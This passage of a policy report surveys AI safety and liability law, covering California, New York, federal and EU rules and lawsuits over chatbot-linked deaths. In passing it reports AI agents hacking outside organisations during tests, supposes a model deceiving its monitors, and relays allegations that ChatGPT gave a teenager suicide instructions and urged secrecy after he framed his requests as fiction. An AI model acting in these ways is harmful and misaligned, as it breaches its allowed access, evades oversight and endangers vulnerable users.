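Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led the group with Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* did not endorse any bill. It argued that developers know far more than anyone else about their models, so to regulate sensibly, a state should first make them share what they know. As a warning, it cited the tobacco industry, which kept its own research on the harms of smoking from the public for decades. The report recommended disclosure of safety practices, whistleblower protections, outside assessments and a system for reporting incidents.

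The group counted actual injuries as evidence, but also modelling, simulations and adversarial tests, which are deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. A legislature that accepted only observed harm could never act before the first catastrophe. The group noted that people can predict the enormous damage a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode.

Researchers were already arguing about how much evidence should come before regulation. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the computer scientists Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned that a very high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They noted that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s had tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence. They proposed 15 regulatory goals meant to help governments find and study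 AI risks, and argued that governments should pursue these first.

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and his co-authors, including Li, argued that regulation should rest on a scientific understanding of the risks, including how much danger AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools. They also called for more transparency and monitoring, and for working out in advance which findings would justify which policies.

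Both papers recommend that governments collect evidence, but they differ more on what could go wrong before it arrives. Casper and his colleagues fear that companies will benefit from ignorance they helped create, while Bommasani's group fears costly rules aimed at the wrong risks. Disclosure laws address part of each concern, which helps explain why they were easier to pass than SB 1047. They postpone the harder question of how bad a test result must be before the state may block a model's release.

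### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, also written by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The California Governor's Office (2025) called the law "responsive to the recommendations in the report". *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. The damage threshold is twice that of SB 1047. Like SB 1047, the law does not cover a single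 death linked to a chatbot.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk and what safeguards it uses. It must follow the framework and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Developers must also release basic information about each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and much sooner if lives are in immediate danger. Because the regulator relies on companies' descriptions of themselves, it needs a way to hear from people who know when those descriptions are wrong. The law protects employees who report serious dangers from retaliation, and large companies must give them an anonymous channel.

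The duty to follow the framework lets the Attorney General enforce what was a voluntary promise. But the developer writes the framework, so it has a reason to keep it vague. Committing to twelve specific tests creates many more ways to break the law than promising "appropriate testing". Publication gives the developer a reason to be more specific, because customers, journalists and rival companies can see when a framework lacks substance.

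Fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50 (2025), or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the threshold. SB 1047 would have allowed much larger fines.

Much of the evidence collected under the law also stays out of public view. According to a copy of the bill from the law firm Sidley, the state's public records law does not apply to incident reports or to developers' assessments of models they use internally. There are good reasons for this, since a detailed account of how someone stole a model could help the next thief. But the exemption leaves independent researchers with less evidence from SB 53 than the expert report might lead one to expect.

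The Legislature recognised that disclosure would not be enough. Its findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), state that safety will also depend on "frontier developers taking due care". SB 53 does not include the legal duty of reasonable care that SB 1047 would have imposed.

Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the California bill publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). OpenAI did not endorse it, but afterwards told reporters it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (Fortune, 2025). Both companies ultimately wanted federal standards.

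### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audits

New York's legislators tried to keep more of SB 1047. In June 2025 they passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The technology industry lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of it with California's text.

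She signed the original bill on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it through chapter amendments, New York's usual way of changing a bill that the governor has agreed to sign. The amendments removed the ban on unsafe deployment and cut the maximum fines by 90 per cent. Legislators kept a shorter deadline for incident reports and won a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee compliance. They also required developers to describe their safety measures "in detail", which leaves less room for a vague framework than California's wording. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

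| | California SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large developer** | Annual revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million spent on computing power | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| **Ban on unreasonably risky deployment** | No | Yes | No |
| **Deadline for incident reports** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

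The amendments to the RAISE Act removed the only provision that could have kept a dangerous model off the market, a ban resembling the one in SB 1047. Under the amended law, a company can carry out its published plan, find a serious danger, disclose a summary of it and still release the model, unless the plan forbids the release.

The amended definition of a critical safety incident is also surprisingly narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. SB 1047 had no such condition, and a state trying to learn about catastrophic risk ought to hear about precursor incidents, such as a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

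Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, which neither of these laws requires. A developer will then no longer be the only judge of whether it is doing what it says. The value of an audit depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own plan could approve a company with a bad plan.

### California's approved auditors

In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors. SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, as CIO Dive reported.

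SB 813 began as a very different bill. In its original version, private organisations chosen by the Attorney General would have certified models as safe (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The law firm Pillsbury told clients in April 2025 that certification could become "a strategic asset that delivers legal protection".

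The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), drops this liability shield and makes an audit that meets the identified standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Under the early draft, a family suing over a death would have had to explain why a state-approved certifier was wrong. The audit is now one piece of evidence among others, and an audit that found faults could help the family.

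The bill also lost its mandatory element. An earlier version would have had a state commission write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The signed law does not require any developer to hire an auditor, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. BSA, a software trade group, objected that California was setting up a system to regulate auditors before deciding where they were needed, and that the bill set few minimum qualifications. The objection to the order is fair if audits remain voluntary. But if more legislatures follow Illinois, California will have spent the intervening time working out what a competent audit looks like.

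### Enforcement and the limits of disclosure

These laws have almost no enforcement record. Of the duties on developers described above, only SB 53's were in force during 2026, and California's Attorney General does not appear to have announced a penalty under it. Companies may be complying, or violations may have gone unnoticed. It is hard for outsiders to tell because the reports are confidential.

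These laws can be criticised because disclosure neither compensates victims nor stops a dangerous model. The RAISE Act gives injured people no right to sue under it, and the fines go to the state. SB 53 gives the emergency office that receives its reports no power to suspend a model. If a developer reported that its system had started deceiving the people monitoring it, the office could file the report but would depend on someone with more authority to act.

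Defenders of these laws can reply that disclosure makes the other tools work better. When a court in a negligence case decides what reasonable care means, it can use published frameworks to compare what the defendant promised with what it did and what its competitors do. Regulators also need to know what models can do before they can write a sensible rule for stopping one.

This argument is persuasive about ordinary injuries and about the next few years of lawmaking. It is little help if a catastrophe comes before further laws are passed, and a better record of carelessness is little use against a judgment-proof developer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for incident reporting, government power to halt catastrophically risky models and liability rules together. The group's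 position is close to treating disclosure as one part of SB 1047 rather than a substitute for it.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have tried to write a national version of these laws. They published a 269-page draft in June 2026 and then split it into separate bills. The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte introduced on 23 July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

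The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places more duties on larger companies. Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Unlike New York's law, the bill counts any theft of weights or loss of control as a critical safety incident, even if no one was hurt. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and earned more than $50 million, must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit of their compliance with it.

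The largest developers, those with at least $10 billion of AI spending and more than $5 billion of revenue over three years, face a stricter review. At least every six months, a federally licensed verification organisation must assess whether their precautions are adequate, as well as whether they kept their promises. Violations of the disclosure and verification duties can bring penalties of up to $1 million a day.

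The bill defines adequate precautions as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is weaker than it sounds because a model can pass without safeguards that any sensible standard of care would require. For example, a model that brings $100 billion of benefits a year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm would pass, because its expected loss is $10 billion a year. It would pass even if its developer left out a $1 billion safeguard that would halve the risk and so save $5 billion a year on average.

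A developer that fails the test would not automatically have to stop. It would have to respond to the findings and publish them, with redactions. The bill sets no specific penalty for inadequate precautions, but later regulations could make corrective action compulsory. The verifier could lose its licence for approving a model that turned out to be inadequately protected, but it would be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, and the developer would pay its fees.

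The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, with renewals. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. SB 1047 would have left the decision to stop a model mainly to the developer. The bill would also prohibit every other federal official, including the president, from using any other route to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

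An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them. It would probably not cover an unconnected person running a downloaded copy, a gap that SB 1047 also left. The bill also does not require developers to build a shutdown capability before they need one.

### Floor or ceiling

The most contested part of the bill is preemption, which means federal law overriding state law. A federal ceiling would prevent states from setting stricter rules than Congress does, while a floor would allow it. Congress had already rejected a much broader ceiling. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt through the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump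 ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft proposed preempting for three years state laws on how companies develop models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) noted that the federal transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years. BSA and another industry group, the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, criticised its preemption clause. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence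 Act of 2026*, 2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The July bill narrowed the ceiling but made it permanent. It barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether "new" protects laws already in force or covers any duty that federal law does not contain. Trahan's office had said that under the June draft the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", which suggests that they would not have continued as separate state requirements.

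The clause's three subjects do not include liability or a duty to keep a shutdown capability. If courts read the clause literally, a state could therefore still pass much of what Newsom vetoed in 2024, but could not add to the milder disclosure rules he signed a year later.

Companies' case for a ceiling is mostly about cost. If one state required quarterly audits and the federal government required annual ones, a developer selling nationwide would have to follow the stricter rule, and a single legislature would in effect set policy for the country. The case for a floor is that Congress acts rarely and may get the standard wrong. The FRONTIER Act matches New York's 72-hour deadline and already includes annual audits, so today's companies would notice little difference. The difference would come later, when a state wanted to respond to what it had learned from an incident. The bill also lets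 federal officials raise but not lower the size thresholds for covered models and companies, although the California Legislature found, in passing SB 53, that smaller developers' models might become dangerous too.

When Newsom signed SB 53, he set a condition for California to give way to national standards, writing that the state would need to take further action if they came to "maintain or exceed" its protections. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reported that he called for "robust, national regulations" when he signed the audit bills a year later.

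In September 2026 Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. By November, Trahan was rewriting the bill to set minimum standards that would displace only less strict state laws. Her version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Politico reported, according to Lau and colleagues, that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Even after the Democrats' midterm victories, her version would need some Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and then Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

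## The European Union: safety duties for large models and strict liability for defective products

The European Union's 2024 AI Act gave the European Commission, the EU's executive, the power to take a dangerous model off the market. The US Congress is still debating who should have that power. The Act also places safety duties on the developers of the largest models that apply before anyone is hurt, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A separate law, the revised Product Liability Directive, covers compensation and counts software as a product. In 2022 the Commission also proposed a law to help victims whose claims fall outside product liability, but withdrew it in 2025.

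### Systemic risk

The Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the models. It must also significantly affect the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

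This is broader than catastrophic harm in the American laws. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and it includes harm to fundamental rights, so it could cover a model that led thousands of employers to reject applicants from one ethnic group. A single death after conversations with a chatbot would probably not qualify, though a pattern of such deaths might.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, though the developer can try to rebut this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. This power partly answers Newsom's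 complaint that SB 1047 would have missed dangerous small models. The Commission can designate a model trained with less computation if it is general-purpose and its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of the leading models, but a specialised biology model still could not be designated.

Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including with adversarial tests, and assess and mitigate the risks it poses across the EU. The developer must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The duty to mitigate goes further than California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. A developer that follows its own plan can still breach Article 55 if the plan leaves a serious risk unaddressed.

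### The Commission's powers and their first use

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask a developer to mitigate a risk if the Commission's evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Where "necessary and appropriate", it may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

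A developer that refuses such a request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. This is a strong form of pre-harm enforcement, but its reach has practical limits. Like SB 1047's shutdown duty, a recall would miss copies that other people have already downloaded, and withdrawing a model from the European market does not stop its developer from running it in California.

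The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or forced a model off the market under these powers. It began in late August with formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in Europe, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The requests therefore covered both speculative risks and a present grievance, the use of copyrighted work.

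The Commission did not name the companies it sent safety questions to. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that MLex had identified OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the companies asked about compliance. According to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026), the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

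It is unclear whether the Act covers the hacks, because they happened during tests. The Act excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. Four members of the European Parliament argue that this leaves Europeans unprotected during testing. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, disagrees in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* He says the Commission can act from the testing phase if a developer's loss of control affects the EU market.

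Article 55 gives Regnier some support, because it requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its use. But that duty applies only to developers of models the Act covers, which may not include an unreleased prototype. The Commission has a stronger case if the model is a version of one already on sale in Europe, or if the developer later releases it.

Staffing also limits enforcement. The AI Office employs about 125 people, which Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the Act, considers far too few. Campaigners have also urged the Commission not to wait. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, said in Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the first three to six months of enforcement were "likely to set the tone for years". In the first four months, the Commission has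 mostly asked questions.

### The Code of Practice and its four risks

Article 55 does not specify which risks a developer must test for. The Commission asked independent experts to fill in the detail in a voluntary Code of Practice, which they finished in July 2025. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, was one of the chairs. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, so it has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

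A company that signs the Code must write a safety framework and decide in advance how much of each systemic risk it will accept. If a model exceeds that level, the company must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. This rule is similar to the ban on unreasonably risky releases that New York's legislators dropped, although under the Code the developer sets the level. Signers must also report a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five days, and a death within ten.

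Companies that sign the Code must also assign four responsibilities internally: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must give the people who hold these responsibilities adequate staff, money, information and computing power, which safety teams need to run their tests. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) supplies a checklist for assigning these roles and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries.

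Every signer must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of people. The first draft, in November 2024, also included large-scale discrimination. In March 2025 the third draft moved discrimination to a secondary list that developers would only have to consider.

CDT Europe, a digital rights group, objected that the change made the assessment of threats to fundamental rights optional. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process over the lack of protection for reliable information. Several of the Act's negotiators, including Benifei, complained to the Commission that a voluntary code was narrowing a law Parliament had passed. The Act's text gave them a good argument, because its definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights and its recitals, the explanatory notes at the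 front of an EU law, mention harmful bias and discrimination.

The drafters reasoned from another part of the same definition, which says that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Help with designing a pathogen plausibly meets this condition, because weaker models can't provide much help. Discrimination fits less easily, because a crude program for sorting job applications can reject women just as reliably as a frontier model can, and the damage depends mostly on the employer using it. The AI Act covers such uses separately, in its rules for "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring and credit.

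The final Code kept the four compulsory risks and also requires developers to search for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. Developers must treat any they find as seriously as the four. The weakness is that developers do the search themselves and have much less work to do if they find nothing.

The drafters' position on discrimination was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) that later amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Job applicants whom an algorithm unfairly rejects must therefore wait for rules on its use, while the Code already requires developers to study the risks of weapons and cyberattacks. The Commission seems to have noticed this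 imbalance, since the list of risks developers must address that it published when enforcement began added threats to fundamental rights after the Code's four.

### What the revised Product Liability Directive covers

A developer can comply with these safety duties and still sell a product that injures people. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) governs whether the injured can recover money. It replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claims over earlier products stay under the old rules, and lawyers have long disputed whether those rules apply to software.

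A directive requires EU countries to change their own laws, and the deadline for this one is also 9 December 2026. It is unclear how many of the 27 countries have done so. Until a country does, one private party normally cannot use the directive to sue another there.

Software counts as a product whether it runs on a phone or a remote server, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The recitals exclude mere information, such as the contents of an e-book. A chatbot's answer is also text, but software generates it, so defendants will probably test whether the exclusion covers it.

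A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers the product's foreseeable use, whether it can keep learning after release, its cybersecurity, any recall, and the needs of its intended users. A manufacturer that still controls a product through updates is also responsible for defects that those updates introduce and for defects that it fails to fix when safety requires an update.

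Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used professionally. Discrimination, a breach of privacy or a purely financial loss is not enough by itself for a claim. The directive also abolishes a €500 threshold for property damage. Countries can no longer cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items, which they previously could at €70 million or more.

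Free and open-source software is exempt if its author developed or supplied it outside commercial activity. If a volunteer publishes a model and a company builds it into a paid product, the company is liable for defects in the whole product, including the model, and the volunteer is not. A large firm that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services is a harder case, because the exemption depends on whether the activity is commercial, not only on the price.

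### A claim under the directive

Suppose Marta, who lives in Lyon and has kidney disease, pays for a health app that a French company built on a general-purpose model. The company released the app in 2027, after France had put the directive into its own law. The app tells her to double her dose of a painkiller. She does, spends two weeks in hospital and loses €6,000 in wages and medical costs.

She can sue the app company as the manufacturer. If a fault in the model made the app unsafe, she can also sue the model's developer as the maker of a defective component, and can recover the full amount from either. A contract term that excludes their liability for injury has no effect.

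Marta has screenshots and hospital records but doesn't know how the app works. If her evidence makes her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence while protecting its trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective. Suppose it complies, and its test results show that the app gave dangerous advice in response to one in every 200 questions about kidney patients and painkillers. The court must then decide whether a patient is entitled to expect better from a health app, and it would very likely say yes. A warning to consult a doctor would help the company's case but wouldn't be decisive.

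Next she has to show that the defect caused her injury. Too much of certain painkillers typically damages kidneys, so the court presumes that it did unless the company can show, for example, that her kidneys had already failed before she took the extra dose. If the evidence had been too technical for her to prove her case even after disclosure, she would only have had to show that a defect or a causal link was likely.

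The company might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The directive generally allows this defence, though countries may restrict it. It fails here because the company's own tests revealed the problem. Marta never has to prove that the company was careless, but the court could reduce her award if she had ignored her doctor's explicit instructions.

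### Why strict liability still requires a defect

Marta nevertheless also has to show that the app was less safe than it should have been, whereas the neighbour suing the blasting firm only has to show that the explosion broke the wall. Her claim has this extra step because a product can hurt someone without being defective. A kitchen knife can cut fingers, for example, but people are entitled to expect it to be sharp.

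A court can easily identify the defect in a badly assembled water heater by comparing it with others from the same factory. When an AI model harms someone, the cause is usually its design, which every copy shares, so this comparison does not help. The court may then have to ask whether a safer design was available and what it would have cost. That is close to asking whether the developer took reasonable care, although the court is judging the model rather than the developer.

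This question would dominate a lawsuit after a mass attack. The victims' families would have to show that the model lacked safeguards that people were entitled to expect. If the developer had used the best known safeguards and the attacker got round them, a court might well find no defect. Some American proposals would make the developer liable even then. The directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance, so a family that won could still face a developer unable to pay the damages.

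The AI Act could help a claimant prove a defect, because a court must take account of a recall or other official safety measure. The court must also presume a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. It is unsettled whether Article 55's duties count as such requirements. If they do, an AI Office finding that a provider breached them would give a claimant much of the proof they need.

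### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022, together with the revised product rules. The directive addressed negligence claims under national law, which could include claims against defendants other than manufacturers, such as an employer that carelessly used a biased hiring tool.

Someone suing over a complicated AI system may be able to show that the defendant was careless but not how the carelessness affected the system's output. The proposal would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. It would also have let them presume this causal link if the claimant proved the carelessness, showed that it had probably influenced the output, and proved that the output caused the harm. The presumption would have been easier to obtain for high-risk systems than for others.

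| | Revised Product Liability Directive | Withdrawn AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| **Who could claim** | Individuals | Individuals and companies |
| **Main thing to prove** | A defect | Carelessness |
| **Discrimination** | Not covered by itself | Covered if national law allowed a claim |
| **Defendants** | Manufacturers, and sometimes importers or sellers | Anyone at fault, including users of AI |

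The proposal had little enthusiastic support. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, wanted liability without fault, because an ordinary consumer has little chance of proving that an AI company was negligent. Companies complained of "more digital red tape", as Zenner recalls in *Europe struggles to address AI liability*, and trade associations questioned the need for a second law when the product rules already covered software. In September 2024, a study by the European Parliament's research service recommended widening the proposal to cover general-purpose AI and, according to Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability*, losses such as discrimination and purely economic harm.

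Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party, was in charge of the file in Parliament. He argued that Europe had "27 different liability laws" and that companies would gain from a common one, but he was prepared to drop the idea if it did not add value (Stieffatre, *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*). His adviser, Kai Zenner, makes the business case more strongly. He argues that clear rules would let insurers price a liability that is now uncertain, which would encourage companies to adopt AI.

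The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament in October 2026 that member states and lawmakers had been unable to agree, according to 72news.ru (2026), a Russian site relaying a Politico report. Both explanations are plausible, since a stalled proposal is easy to drop when simplifying the law.

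The question came up again after the summer's hacks. In the October debate Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Her comparison is a good argument for the law Europe already has, because the revised product rules would cover the charger and much consumer AI. They would not help a company whose servers an AI agent broke into during a test, because the company is not an individual and the developer may not have placed the model on the market. The company would have to prove negligence under national law, without the help on evidence and causation that the withdrawn directive would have provided. Van Sparrentak wants a new liability act that covers testing and development, which would address this case more directly.

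Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of Voss's own party, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. The Act lets the Commission fine the developer, but the fine does not pay for the victim's servers. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems* reports that a study the Parliament published in July 2025 went well beyond both 2022 proposals and called for strict liability for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) lists "rogue artificial intelligence agents" among Europe's recent troubles, alongside drought and Russian attacks, and promises to simplify digital rules further.

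## Lawsuits over deaths and injuries linked to chatbots

The United States has no statute that makes software a product, as the EU's revised directive does. Families who blame a chatbot for a death have therefore asked courts to apply ordinary negligence and product liability law, which judges developed for things such as cars and water heaters. Their suits are the main American test of liability for realised harms. In two years they have led to one important early ruling, a settlement and many unproven allegations, but no jury appears to have decided whether a chatbot caused a death.

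### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets people talk to invented characters. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she alleged that he started using the app shortly after he turned 14 and that his mental health soon declined severely. She also alleged that he fell in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* and that its replies encouraged him to die.

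The companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, order of 21 May 2025). Conway therefore did not decide whether the app had harmed anyone.

The judge let most of the claims go ahead. She held that Character.AI counted as a product where Garcia complained about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", such as the lack of age checks and of a way to report problems. On this approach, a parent can sue over an app that lets a child talk to it for months without checking the child's age, but not over a bleak story that a character tells.

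In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls this distinction nonsensical, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app says to people. He has a point about features such as flattery, which consist entirely of words. He also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars the government from requiring age checks online, so an app can't be defective for lacking them. The Supreme Court weakened that argument a month after Conway's ruling, when it upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check ages.

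The companies argued more broadly that users have a free-speech right to receive what the characters write. Conway allowed them to assert that right on their users' behalf, according to the Free Speech Center, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page on the case by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she was wrong. The critics are probably right that chatbot output is speech in some sense. But courts allow liability for some speech, such as fraud, and a missing age check is further from the core of free expression than a chatbot's sentence about death. Even if the companies had won on this point, they could still have faced a trial over other parts of the design.

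Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. Goldman fears that this could make any company that supplies a model strictly liable for whatever others build with it. The ruling was narrower, since Garcia had alleged that Google "substantially participated" in integrating its models into the app. A developer that only sells access to a model could argue that it did not substantially participate in integrating it.

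The parties announced a settlement in January 2026. A defendant in federal court usually can't immediately appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss a case, so no higher court had reviewed Conway's reasoning by then. Other judges may find it persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed suicide instructions and urged him to hide his intentions from his family. According to their complaint, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. Orlins reports these figures in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a newsletter sharply critical of the company.

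OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and attributes it at least partly to his "misuse" of the product. It points out that its terms of service forbid users to ask for advice about suicide (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). OpenAI says Adam told the chatbot that he had first had suicidal thoughts at 11, that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help, and that a higher dose of medication had worsened his depression. By its count, ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, and he got round its safeguards by saying he was building a character for a story. The chat logs are under seal, so outsiders can't check either side's selection from them.

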